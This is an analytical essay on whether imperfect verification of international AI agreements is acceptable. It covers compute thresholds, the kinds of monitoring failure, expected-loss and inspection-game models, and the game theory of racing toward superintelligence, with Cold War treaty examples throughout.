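# When flawed verification is good enough: political acceptability and imperfection in arms-control-style agreements on AI

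## Verification, its flaws and who judges them

In an arms-control-style agreement, states agree to limit or disclose an activity that affects their security. The best-known examples are the treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles. Researchers have begun to work out what similar agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) might look like. Governments might promise, for example, not to build systems above a certain size. Each government would want to know whether the others were keeping the promise, but any monitoring system would miss some violations, so each would have to decide whether to sign anyway.

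Whether flawed verification is good enough depends on which violations it would miss and who would bear the consequences. It also depends on the difference between monitoring, verification and enforcement, which ordinary speech blurs. Edward Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, an essay for the Arms Control Association, defines monitoring as gathering data relevant to an obligation, such as satellite photographs, shipping records or an inspector's count of missiles. Verification is a judgement, made at the political level, about whether a party is keeping the obligation. Enforcement is the rewards for compliance and the penalties for a breach that follow from that judgement. Inspectors in the field only monitor. Ifft notes that they may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", since they saw one place on one day and the judgement may need evidence from elsewhere.

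*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, describes how analysts discard unreliable data, compare sources and build up a picture of the other country's forces. Some of that picture stays unclear however hard they work, and political leaders then have to decide what the uncertainty means. Writers on AI often use the word "verification" for the whole process, from collecting data to making the final judgement, as Harack, Trager and colleagues do in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a long study from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative.

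The inspected state is the state that shows it is complying, and the inspecting state is the state or international body that checks. (Harack and colleagues call them the Prover and the Verifier.) Most parties are both at once, which limits what they demand, because a government that asks for the right to walk through foreign data centres is offering the same access to its own. A state can gather some evidence without permission, using its own satellites, sensors and intelligence services. These "national technical means" supplied most of what Washington and Moscow knew about each other's missiles. Declarations, notifications and site visits require the other side's help.

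### Why AI agreements target computing hardware

Developers create an AI model through a training run, a very long calculation over a large body of text, images or other data. The calculation runs on AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of simple sums in parallel. Developers install these chips by the thousand in data centres, which are buildings with large power supplies and cooling systems. Later, shorter runs adjust the model's behaviour, which is called fine-tuning. Using the finished model is called inference.

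Training runs have a natural unit of size, the floating-point operation or FLOP, which is one elementary piece of arithmetic. A compute threshold is a limit in that unit: no run above so many FLOP, or none without a licence. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of that year at about 10^25 FLOP. The sum behind a threshold is short:

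total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Ten thousand such chips would perform 10^25 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. One thousand would take about 290 days. So an inspecting state that knows how many chips a country has, and roughly how fast they are, can estimate an upper limit on what that country could have trained in a year without knowing what the chips were doing.

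Data and algorithms, the other two ingredients of AI, cannot be verified in the same way. Data can be copied perfectly, so a state that claims to have deleted a dataset has no good way to prove that it kept no copy. Algorithms exist in code and in researchers' heads, so governing them would mean governing people, and they are among the industry's most closely guarded secrets. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) finds similar problems with the software in military drones: inspectors may be unable to read it, it leaves no visible mark when it runs, and its owners do not want to show it to anyone.

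Chips are objects. They come out of a narrow supply chain, in which the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that cutting-edge chips require and Taiwan's TSMC dominates their manufacture. There is also a finite number of them. Harack and colleagues point out that this helps with the most awkward part of verification, showing that something is *not* happening: the more of a country's chips inspectors can tie to declared and permitted work, the fewer remain for anything else. (Secret chip production would spoil the count.)

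*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the FLOP threshold as only a proxy for danger. A better rule might require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe, but the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to write that rule. Algorithms also improve, so the same number of operations may produce a more capable system each year.

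Counting chips does not reveal what they compute. In satellite images, a data centre that trains a forbidden model can look the same as one that serves ordinary customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore divides verification into checking that a state's declared uses of large-scale computing are what it claims and checking that there are no undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centres.

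### Four ways monitoring can fall short

The most obvious flaw is a missed violation. A state that has agreed to a compute threshold could split one forbidden training run into a thousand small jobs across several declared data centres. Harack and colleagues think random checks on small jobs would be enough to catch a large attempt like this, and the arithmetic partly supports them. If inspectors examine one job in 200, there is less than a 1% chance that they examine none of the thousand. But they also have to recognise a fragment when they examine it. If they have only a one-in-ten chance of doing so each time, the chance of missing the whole scheme rises to about 60%.

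Detection can also come too late. If inspectors read a data centre's usage logs twice a year, a 29-day training run can end months before they read about it. The inspecting state would then get proof of the violation only after the violator had its model.

Verification can also produce false alarms. An inspecting state might see electricity use jump at a declared data centre and suspect a secret training run, when the cause is a surge in customer demand. Such mistakes can seriously damage an agreement. Ifft recalls Cold War enthusiasts who mistook earthquakes for nuclear tests and pipeline fires for attempts to blind satellites, and governments that felt forced to pronounce on compliance before they had properly analysed the data. Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If a country runs 10,000 large, lawful computing jobs a year, a test that wrongly flags 1% of them will raise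 100 false suspicions a year.

An agreement may also leave some activity uncovered. If it limits training but not inference, for example, a state could get considerably better results from a permitted model by using more computing power each time the model works on a problem, as developers of "reasoning" models already do. Better inspectors would not help, because the agreement allows this.

Fixing one of these flaws can worsen another. An alarm that goes off at smaller jumps in electricity use will miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms. Nuclear inspectors have had to quantify this trade-off. In 1977 an advisory group gave the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, provisional figures for detection time, detection probability, the probability of a false alarm and the quantity of material that should cause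 concern. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group offered these figures as guidelines, not requirements. For AI, Wasil and colleagues sensibly ask for warning that is "early" (before the violator gains a meaningful advantage) and "reliable" (detection is very likely), but they give no figures for either.

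A flaw's severity is how much it matters, which depends on the size of the violation it could hide, for how long, and how likely anyone is to exploit it. No government should give a gap that could conceal a university-sized experiment for a month the same weight as one that could conceal the world's largest training run for a year. Residual risk is the danger that remains with the agreement and its monitoring in place.

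### Perfect verification has never existed

Ever since the first arms control treaties, governments have signed some with known gaps in their monitoring. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is instructive because its monitoring was so good for its time. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let each side's inspectors onto the other's soil. Secretary of State George Shultz defended it before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on May 16, 1988, in testimony that Gottemoeller quotes in *LOOKING BACK*, a retrospective on the treaty. "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," he said. He added that the administration judged the treaty's successive layers of procedures to be enough for effective verification, and that they would "get the job done".

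The Reagan administration was disinclined to trust Moscow, and the president had repeatedly accused the Soviets of violating earlier agreements, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Secret Paper Fuels Debate on Arms Pact*. Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms adviser, was blunter than Shultz about the gap in verification. *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reported that he told the same committee that no verification regime could guarantee against some missiles being hidden in the expanses of the Soviet Union. He said the regime could, however, ensure that the Soviets could keep a militarily significant secret force only at great cost and risk.

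Inspectors can prove that a banned missile exists by finding it, but failing to find one proves little, because they may have gone to the wrong site, or to the right site in the wrong week. Soviet geography made this problem worse but did not create it. Ifft concludes that an international body may know enough to declare a state in breach but should still be careful about certifying that a state is in compliance. He also warns that anyone who takes this principle to extremes will never settle a compliance question.

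AI agreements have the same problem, and the usual remedy is to combine several verification methods. Wasil and colleagues write, "No single method is foolproof," and hope that the strengths of some will cover the weaknesses of others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone. The benefit of combining layers depends heavily on their independence. Two layers that each miss one violation in ten will together miss one in a hundred if they fail for unrelated reasons. If a single trick defeats both, they will still miss one in ten, and the second layer will add confidence without catching any more violations.

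### Who has to agree

The technical quality of a monitoring system depends on what it can detect, how quickly it does so and how often it errs. An agreement is politically acceptable if the people whose consent it needs will accept its terms and the risk that remains. Technical quality and political acceptability often diverge. The 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons had a verification protocol of about 500 pages. The 2002 Moscow Treaty, which also dealt with long-range nuclear weapons, had no verification provisions, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told senators that none were needed because neither side had an interest in evading it. Washington's view of Russia had changed in those eleven years, while monitoring technology had not got worse. *The politics of verification*, a chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, points out that a technical problem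 stays solved once it is solved, while détente can turn into confrontation almost overnight.

Even good monitoring is of no use if a party refuses to allow it. New reporting functions built into AI chips might yield excellent evidence, but a government has no practical way to examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip and confirm that the same circuits are not also used to spy on it. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the VCDNP, a Vienna centre that works on disarmament, states that any successful system must be acceptable to all parties, as well as feasible and effective.

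Political leaders come first among those who must consent, because they decide whether ambiguous evidence is a threat and take the blame if they get it wrong. Legislatures can still block an agreement that leaders support. The INF Treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and so did New START, START's successor, which passed in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, six more than it needed. A negotiator cannot satisfy critics who want monitoring to reveal more without alarming those who want it to reveal less. The Congressional Research Service records that some critics of New START objected that its monitoring might reveal too little about Russian forces, and others that it might reveal too much about American ones.

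Militaries have a say because they may come to depend on the chips that an agreement would count, and they will not want a rival to know where all of those chips are. Their endorsement also influences legislators. In 1988 the US defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, and Admiral William Crowe, the country's top military officer, both testified for the INF Treaty. Intelligence agencies make many of the judgments about how a treaty partner might cheat and whether anyone would notice. They may also refuse to make some of their evidence public, since it can reveal how they obtained it.

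AI companies are a new group on this list. Governments owned the missiles covered by Cold War treaties, whereas private firms have driven most of the advance in AI, and inspectors would enter their buildings and possibly see their trade secrets. The companies have no vote on a treaty, but they have technical knowledge that governments lack. Harack and colleagues expect that adding new monitoring functions to chips might require active help from designers such as Nvidia and Huawei. The last judge is the other state, whose own leaders, generals, spies and firms have to reach the same conclusion.

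Flaws in verification became a more pressing issue in September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to open a government dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios reported that month. Harack and colleagues (2025) judged that rules on what data centres compute could not be verified if states adopted them immediately, but could be after about five years of serious effort. Any agreement on such rules in the next year or two would therefore have to start with large and well-understood flaws.

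## Comparing a flawed agreement with no agreement

If a government rejects a flawed agreement, its rival carries on without limits. The government therefore has to weigh the flaws against what the rival would do otherwise. A short formula sets out the comparison. It puts everything the government fears, such as AI accidents, an attack or falling behind, on a single scale of loss, and it has seven terms:

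- L0 is the expected loss with no agreement.
- LC is the loss if both sides comply.
- K is the cost of the agreement itself, including inspections and lawful work that it prevents.
- q is the chance that the other side commits a significant violation.
- d is the chance that monitoring finds such a violation in time.
- R is the loss from a violation that monitoring finds in time.
- V is the loss from a violation that monitoring misses or finds too late.

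expected loss with the agreement = K + (1 − q) × LC + q × [d × R + (1 − d) × V]

The government should sign if this total is below L0. A discovery counts towards d only if a response can still deny the violator the benefit. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a paper on inspection theory, uses the term "critical time" for the longest delay that still meets an agreement's objectives.

As an illustration, let L0 be 100, LC 40, K 10, R 60 and V 130. If both sides were certain to comply, the total would be 50, half the loss with no agreement. A missed violation is worse than no agreement, because only the honest side has held back.

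If q is 0.3 and the monitoring is worthless (d = 0), the expected loss is 10 + 28 + 39 = 77. The agreement is still better than no agreement, because the other side will probably comply anyway. If q is 0.8, the expected loss with worthless monitoring rises to 122. Each ten-percentage-point increase in d reduces that loss by 5.6, so the agreement is better only if d is above 0.39. If q is still 0.8 but the loss from a missed violation is 300 instead of 130, d has to be above 0.82. The table gives the break-even value of d for these cases and one in between.

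| Chance of a significant violation (q) | Break-even d if V = 130 | Break-even d if V = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none needed | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | none needed | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.82 |

When Rumsfeld defended the Moscow Treaty's lack of verification provisions, he was in effect claiming that q was low. If he was right, their absence was only a minor flaw.

Detection reduces the loss from a violation only by the difference between V and R. If a government could do nothing about a violation after finding it, R would equal V and d would drop out of the formula. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that AI monitoring would be close to this case if it found a forbidden training run only after the developer had copied the model.

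Each state makes the comparison with its own numbers, and both must find the agreement better than no agreement. Daley points out that a state with a large and durable lead would have no incentive to take part in monitoring. In the example, a leading state that put its own L0 at 45 would reject even an agreement that both sides were certain to keep, because its loss under that agreement would be 50. Better monitoring would therefore not change its decision.

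### When the risk of detection deters cheating

So far q has been a fixed number, like the chance of rain. But a government that is thinking of cheating will consider its chances of getting away with it. Suppose it gains G from a violation that inspectors miss and loses P from one that they catch, both compared with complying. The expected value of cheating is then

(1 − d) × G − d × P

which is negative when d is greater than G/(G + P). With G at 40 and P at 60, the threshold is 0.4. Monitoring that misses almost six violations in ten would still make cheating a bad bet. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition from the other direction: the inspected state complies if the chance of a miss is below 1/(1 + G/P), which is 0.6 here.

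The size of P matters as much as the quality of the monitoring. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if the violator also fears consequences that outweigh the gain. Those consequences might be the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or measures that go further. If a violator expects only some bad press and a diplomatic protest, P might be 10, and the threshold rises to 0.8. If P is zero, imperfect monitoring will not deter violations. *Incentives for Cheating Given Imperfect Detection* (1998), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, likewise found that a violator's optimal level of cheating is high when political sanctions are small and low when they are large.

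The Heritage Foundation, in *The Verification Issue*, complained that American officials had relaxed their standards during SALT, the US-Soviet arms talks of the 1970s, partly because they assumed that the mere possibility of detection deterred violations. Whatever one thinks of SALT, the complaint is logically sound, because a possibility of detection is only a value of d, and nobody can tell whether d is high enough to deter violations without knowing G and P.

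Governments rarely know either figure for a rival. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991), written at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, handles this by supposing that the partner may be one of three types: a complier, which keeps the treaty regardless; a violator, which breaks it regardless; or a "deterrable" state, which would like to cheat but won't if the monitoring is good enough. Suppose the inspecting state thinks its partner has a 20% chance of being a complier, 20% of being a violator and 60% of being a deterrable state with the G and P above. If d is 0.39, the deterrable state cheats, q is 0.8 and the agreement barely breaks even. If d is 0.41, only the violator cheats, q falls to 0.2 and the expected loss drops from about 100 to about 62.

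A difference of two percentage points in detection matters this much only because it crosses the threshold for deterrence, and nobody can see exactly where that threshold is. Weissenberger notes that a small error near the threshold can have serious consequences, so some margin of safety seems natural. The same analysis also gives a case for leaving out monitoring when the partner is almost certain to comply anyway, because checking may then do more harm through false accusations than good through deterrence.

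Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies this reasoning to a pause in advanced AI development by two rival countries. In an illustrative example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the rival does not respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the rival advances. Compared with cooperating, secretly advancing gains 0.7 if it works and loses 1.5 if the rival finds out in time and restarts its own programme. The threshold is therefore 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%.

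At that level of detection, a country that did try to break out would still succeed 68% of the time, so deterring violations requires much less detection than stopping them. A government that wanted to limit the chance of a successful breakout to 10% would need 90% detection, and it might not find a partner willing to accept that much monitoring. On Gan's cost figures, the most monitoring that either country would accept at the start of the pause gives a detection rate of about 49%.

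All this assumes that successful cheating benefits the cheater. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute that assumption for a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at almost all cognitive tasks. They argue that the race would risk war, loss of control over the AI and an extreme concentration of power at home. A rational state would therefore prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone, and would race only if it thought the other side was racing. They call this a trust dilemma, whereas Gan's game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by advancing regardless of what the other does, unless monitoring changes the incentives.

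Katzke and Futerman give an example in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1, and restraint while the other races 0. A state with those preferences should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so they conclude that verification could be far from perfect. But this result depends heavily on the low value assigned to racing alone. If that value were 9, the state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back. At 10 or more, no level of confidence would be enough. A government that believes it can control superintelligence will value getting there first at more than 2, and its rival may not know that it believes this.

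### Why some cheating and some checking persist

*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation that it may have an interest in violating. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned early studies of such games in the 1960s. These games also include the inspector's own incentives, so cheating does not always disappear.

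Avenhaus illustrates this with fare-dodging on public transport in Munich. If every passenger paid, ticket checks would waste money and the operator would stop them, but without checks nobody would pay. An equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, therefore requires both to act partly at random. With illustrative figures of 3 euros for the fare, 60 for the fine and 1.50 for each check, the operator checks 5% of passengers, so a dodger would pay an average of 3 euros in fines, the same as the fare. About 2.5% of passengers dodge, at which point the fines just cover the cost of the checks.

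In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that the inspectors were recovering only about half their cost. Avenhaus suspects this was partly because habitual dodgers had learned to recognise them. Arms inspectors with a predictable routine would have the same problem.

In the corresponding arms-control model, with inspection costs left out, a state complies fully if detection is good enough and there are no false alarms. Costly false alarms upset this. An inspector who was sure that the other side was complying would rather not check, since a check could then produce nothing except a false alarm. But if the inspector stopped, the other side would cheat. In equilibrium, the chance of a violation is

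1 / [1 + (V − R)/F × d/a]

where F is what a false alarm costs the inspector, a is the chance that checking a compliant state produces one, and d is the chance that a check catches a violation. With V and R as in the first example, F at 10, d at 0.5 and a at 5%, the state cheats about 1.4% of the time. If a rises to 20%, it cheats about 5.4% of the time. More false alarms make the inspector more reluctant to check, so it takes more cheating to make checking worthwhile.

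If a false alarm also lowers the inspected state's payoff by 10, the inspector in the first case checks about 81% of the time. Each check has a 50% chance of catching a violation, so the overall detection rate is about 0.4, the deterrence threshold given earlier. If each check caught 80% of violations, the inspector would need to check only about half the time. *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman 1989) finds that the better the verification technology is, the less often a state will use it. This example is one way to understand that paradox. An observer who counted inspections would then think that a state with better technology was neglecting its monitoring.

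O'Neill, in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, describes how a better system's alarms can be harder to interpret because the system deters cheating. Suppose that under a poor system, which catches half of violations and gives false alarms 5% of the time, the partner cheats 30% of the time. When the alarm goes off, there is an 81% chance that the partner is cheating. A better system catches 80% of violations, gives false alarms 4% of the time and deters the partner enough that it cheats only 2% of the time. When that system's alarm goes off, the chance of a real violation is just 29%. A legislature that demanded clear evidence from every alarm would therefore choose the worse system.

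The inspector can restore full compliance by giving up some discretion. Avenhaus shows that if the inspector always checks and credibly announces in advance how many false alarms it will tolerate, there is an equilibrium in which the inspected state complies. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this leadership in *Inspection games*. This result is a reason to write the inspection schedule and alarm criteria into an agreement, so that a government that has come to trust its partner cannot quietly drop them.

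### What changes when the game repeats

Agreements last for years, and inspectors often have a limited number of visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends a model by Dresher in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods while the inspected party keeps count. The smallest case has one inspection and two periods. If the inspector always chooses the same period, the inspected party can safely cheat in the other. With G at 40 and P at 60, the inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first period with a probability of two in seven, or about 29%, which is just high enough to make immediate cheating no better than waiting.

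If the inspector can commit to a plan like this, the inspected party will comply as long as the inspector has visits left. In the two-period case, it cheats only when the inspector has already used the visit, which happens 29% of the time. A treaty with an annual quota is therefore weakest after the last visit of the year, and inspectors should try to keep a visit in reserve.

Repetition also gives a potential violator more to lose. If discovery would end the agreement, P includes the benefits the violator would have received in later years. Suppose these are worth 20 a year and the government values each year at 80% of the one before. The lost benefits are then worth 80. With G at 40 and no other penalty, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter. For a government that values each year at only half the one before, the lost benefits would be worth 20, and the chance of detection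 would have to be two in three. Since no third party can force a great power to comply, arms control has to rely heavily on this sort of penalty.

But the threat of later punishment stops working if a single violation can settle the competition for good, because a state that has won no longer needs the agreement. In Gan's game, for example, there are no later rounds in which to punish a breakout that the rival does not discover in time.

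### Can a flawed agreement be worse than none?

An honest state may worry that it would be safer with no agreement, because under a flawed one it could hold back while the other side cheated and wrongly believe it was protected. If V plus K is less than L0, the agreement is better at any value of q and d, because even its worst outcome is better than no agreement. In the first example, this condition holds when V is below 90. The worry is justified only if a missed violation does more harm than open competition would and is also fairly likely.

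V rises because the honest side holds back alone. In Gan's game, a state that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6, compared with 1.0 for racing. Waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe, which Gan puts at 40% if both states advance and 20% if only one does, but the state that waits loses its share of control over the technology. Its choice depends on how much it values control (4 in Gan's example) compared with survival (1). If the value of survival rose above 3, waiting would be better than racing and V would no longer exceed L0. But the threat to restart would then no longer deter cheating, because a state that would rather wait than race has no reason to restart when it catches its rival.

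False assurance does harm mainly by leading a government to overestimate d, the share of violations its monitoring would catch. Suppose q is 0.8 and a government believes that d is 60%. It calculates an expected loss of 88 and signs. If d is actually 20%, the expected loss is 111, and the government should have refused. It may also cut spending on intelligence or neglect its own research because it feels safe, which also raises V.

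A government can influence all of these terms. It can keep using its satellites and spies, so that the agreement adds to what it already knows. It can also keep chips, staff and safety research ready for a restart, so that a violation does it less harm. With q at 0.8, reducing V from 300 to 130 lowers the level of detection it needs from 0.82 to 0.39. Reducing V that much may be far easier than doubling the performance of the monitoring.

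The readiness that helps an honest state restart quickly also helps a cheating state break out quickly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers agreements that rely on functions built into AI chips, acknowledges that an agreement based on verification may look less stable for this reason. It suggests judging each type of agreement by how much it would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. It favours verification on that test, arguing that verification would make a large lead harder to build.

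American and Soviet diplomats had a version of this argument in the late 1950s, during talks on a nuclear test ban. According to the SIPRI chapter on the politics of verification, the Soviet ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, complained that the two sides were arguing about how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. An American might have replied that there was no point in shooting the bear if nothing could preserve the skin. The chapter describes real advantages in the Soviet view, which was to take the skin first and then preserve it as well as possible. That is good advice if a missed violation leaves the honest side about as well off as having no agreement (V is about the same as L0), but not if it could leave that side much worse off than before.

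### What the formula leaves out

Nobody has a reliable figure for q or V. A government can try a range of values, but averaging q and V separately can understate the expected loss. Suppose d is 0.5 and officials see two equally likely situations. In one, AI progress is gradual, q is 0.2 and V is 130. In the other, a short lead could be decisive, which makes cheating more tempting and more harmful, so q is 0.8 and V is 300. The average values, 0.5 and 215, give an expected loss of 99, just low enough to sign. But the expected losses in the two situations are 61 and 162, which average 112, too high to sign. This figure is higher because the rival is most likely to cheat when cheating does the most damage. L0 is just as uncertain, and a government that makes the most pessimistic assumptions about cheating should not make the most optimistic ones about an unrestricted race.

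Comparing expected losses also puts a setback and a permanent defeat on the same scale. With q at 0.3 and no monitoring, the agreement's expected loss of 77 combines a 70% chance of losing 50 with a 30% chance of losing 140. If 140 includes permanent domination by a rival, a government might reasonably refuse the agreement, since it would not get another chance. Having no agreement can also be irreversible, if the race ends in an AI system that nobody can control. A state can usually withdraw from a treaty that isn't working, provided it discovers the problem in time.

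Finally, officials within a government make different estimates. Suppose again that d is 0.5. A foreign ministry that puts q at 0.3 and V at 130 calculates an expected loss of about 67 and wants to sign. A defence ministry that puts q at 0.8 and V at 300 calculates a loss of 162 and wants to refuse. Raising d to 0.9 would hardly matter to the foreign ministry, whose expected loss would fall to 58, but it would reduce the defence ministry's to 85, which is low enough for it to agree.

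## When higher stakes excuse flaws and when they do not

A government that fears an unrestricted AI race has a reason to accept an agreement that inspectors can only partly check. In the formula, a worse race means a higher L0, which makes any agreement look better by comparison. In the most demanding of the earlier cases, the chance of a significant violation (q) is 0.8 and the loss from a missed one (V) is 300. With L0 at 100, monitoring had to find 82% of violations in time. If L0 doubles to 200 and nothing else changes, it has to find only 30%.

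Harack and colleagues argue the opposite. When the stakes are high, they write, a state may regard a hidden violation as an unacceptable danger and so demand more reliable verification. If nobody can supply it, there may be no agreement, even though every state would have preferred one. They contrast two treaties. Governments spent decades solving the verification problem of the Chemical Weapons Convention before they agreed to it. But they accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them.

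This argument concerns V. If V doubles to 600 along with L0, monitoring has to find 69% of violations, more than twice the share it needed when only L0 rose.

Even so, the 69% detection now needed is less than the original 82%, because the two losses are not equally likely. A government suffers L0 for certain if it refuses the agreement, but if it signs, it suffers V only when the other side cheats and the monitoring misses it. At the original break-even point, the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.18, or about 14%, so V has to rise by about seven points to cancel a one-point rise in L0. With L0 at 200, V would have to reach about 1,000 before the government again needed 82% detection.

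That calculation favors the agreement too much, though, because it holds the other losses fixed. If a race has become twice as dangerous, so has restarting one after catching a cheat, which raises R. The danger that remains when both sides comply may also grow. If LC, R, V and L0 all double and only the cost of the agreement stays the same, monitoring has to find 80% of violations, hardly fewer than before. Higher stakes excuse flaws only if they worsen the race more than they worsen the agreement's failures, and whether they do depends on what the danger is.

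### Danger to both sides and danger from the other side

Suppose the main fear is that a developer loses control of a very capable AI system. The system would harm the country that built it as well as its rivals, so a government that cheats also endangers itself. The honest side loses little by holding back, since joining the race would not have protected it. V might even be lower than L0, because one developer working alone has less reason to cut corners than two racing each other.

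Now suppose the main fear is that a rival gains a lasting military advantage. The cheater then gains what the honest side loses, so V is well above L0. The larger gain also makes cheating more tempting, which raises q.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, includes both fears in one model. Two countries each decide whether to pause or to build superintelligence. If neither builds, both get 0. A country that builds keeps control of its system with probability 1 − p, in which case it gains W and the other loses W. With probability p, nobody controls the system and both countries lose D. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system affects the payoffs.

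Let W be 10 and D be 90. If the chance of losing control is 5%, the payoffs are as follows, with country A's first in each cell.

| p = 5% | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both build and end up with −4.5, although both would have preferred 0.

If the chance of losing control is 20%, the game changes.

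| p = 20% | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A builds** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, like Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Each country does best by making the same choice as the other, whether that is to pause or to build.

Building alone stops being worth the risk when p, the probability of catastrophe, is greater than W/(W + D), where W is the benefit of winning and D is the harm of catastrophe. This threshold is 50% if the harm equals the benefit, 10% if the harm is nine times as large, and 1% if it is 99 times as large.

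### Deterrence in one game, reassurance in the other

In the prisoner's dilemma, monitoring has to deter cheating. Suppose the only consequence for a country caught building in secret is a return to an even race. With p at 5%, a country that cheats gains 5 if it goes undetected and loses 4.5 if it is caught. By the earlier rule, G/(G + P), the chance of detection has to be above 53%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of p and for a prize twice as large.

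| Chance of losing control (p) | Detection needed, prize of 10 | Detection needed, prize of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 91% |
| 5% | 53% | 76% |
| 8% | 22% | 61% |
| 10% | none | 50% |
| 20% | none | none |

Weaker monitoring is enough as the shared danger grows down each column, but monitoring has to improve as the prize grows across each row. Someone who says only that "the stakes are higher" could mean that either the danger or the prize has grown.

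In the assurance game, cheating on a partner that keeps its word is a mistake even if nobody finds out. Monitoring therefore has to reassure each side that the other is pausing. Katzke and Futerman point out that this kind of verification does not change the payoffs. With p at 20%, a country should pause if it is more than 44% confident that its rival will.

The essay is right that the harm from losing the race has no effect on which game the countries are in, but it does affect how much reassurance they need. If the harm were 50 instead of 10, a country would have to be 71% confident before it paused. So the argument that high stakes call for better verification still has some force in an assurance game. Baker (2023) makes the related point in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that weak verification gives a state more reason to break an agreement before the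 other side can.

Both payoff tables assume that the two governments agree about p. If A thinks p is 20% and B thinks it is 5%, A would be happy to pause alongside B, but B will cheat unless the chance of detection is above 53%. A's fear of catastrophe may be a good reason for A to sign, but it does not restrain B, and A could easily wrongly assume that B is just as frightened.

### Would a lead be decisive?

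Those who expect a decisive lead tend to see AI agreements as naive. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful", in a passage quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that if the United States alone stopped developing superintelligence, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed out that the chief executive of the Chinese firm Alibaba had announced a plan to develop superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

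*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) offers a more formal version. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down for safety loses security if its rival keeps going, so both continue at a pace that neither would choose for the world as a whole. But the definition includes only the two capabilities, so losing control of an AI system cannot reduce anyone's security under it. The prisoner's dilemma therefore follows from the definition.

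The argument about timing behind that definition is better. Strategic defeat looks immediate, while loss of control lies in the future, and governments often care less about future harm. If officials gave a later catastrophe half its weight, D in the example would count as 45, and p would have to reach 18% instead of 10% before the prisoner's dilemma became an assurance game.

By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. It assumes that a country which races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. At the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty it examines, its formulas imply that a joint pause in a winner-takes-all race between equals becomes stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. If the loser still got 30% of the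 winner's benefit, this threshold would be about 0.8. For a country to pause even while its rival raced, the threshold would be about 8.9.

Between 1.6 and 8.9, each country will pause only if it trusts the other to do so. Both race below that range and pause above it. Roussel and colleagues also describe a fourth situation, "Subversion", in which a leading country pauses for safety and a trailing one races because it sees a chance to overtake. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, the trailing country will join a pause only if losing control is at least about 3.6 times as bad as winning safely is good.

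This reverses Daley's worry that the leader would be the one to stay out. In the moratorium model, the leader is still likely to win after both sides pause, so it loses little by pausing, whereas Daley has in mind a monitoring scheme that erodes the lead by warning the other side. A leader might therefore accept limits that freeze its advantage but reject ones that let its rival catch up, however good the monitoring is.

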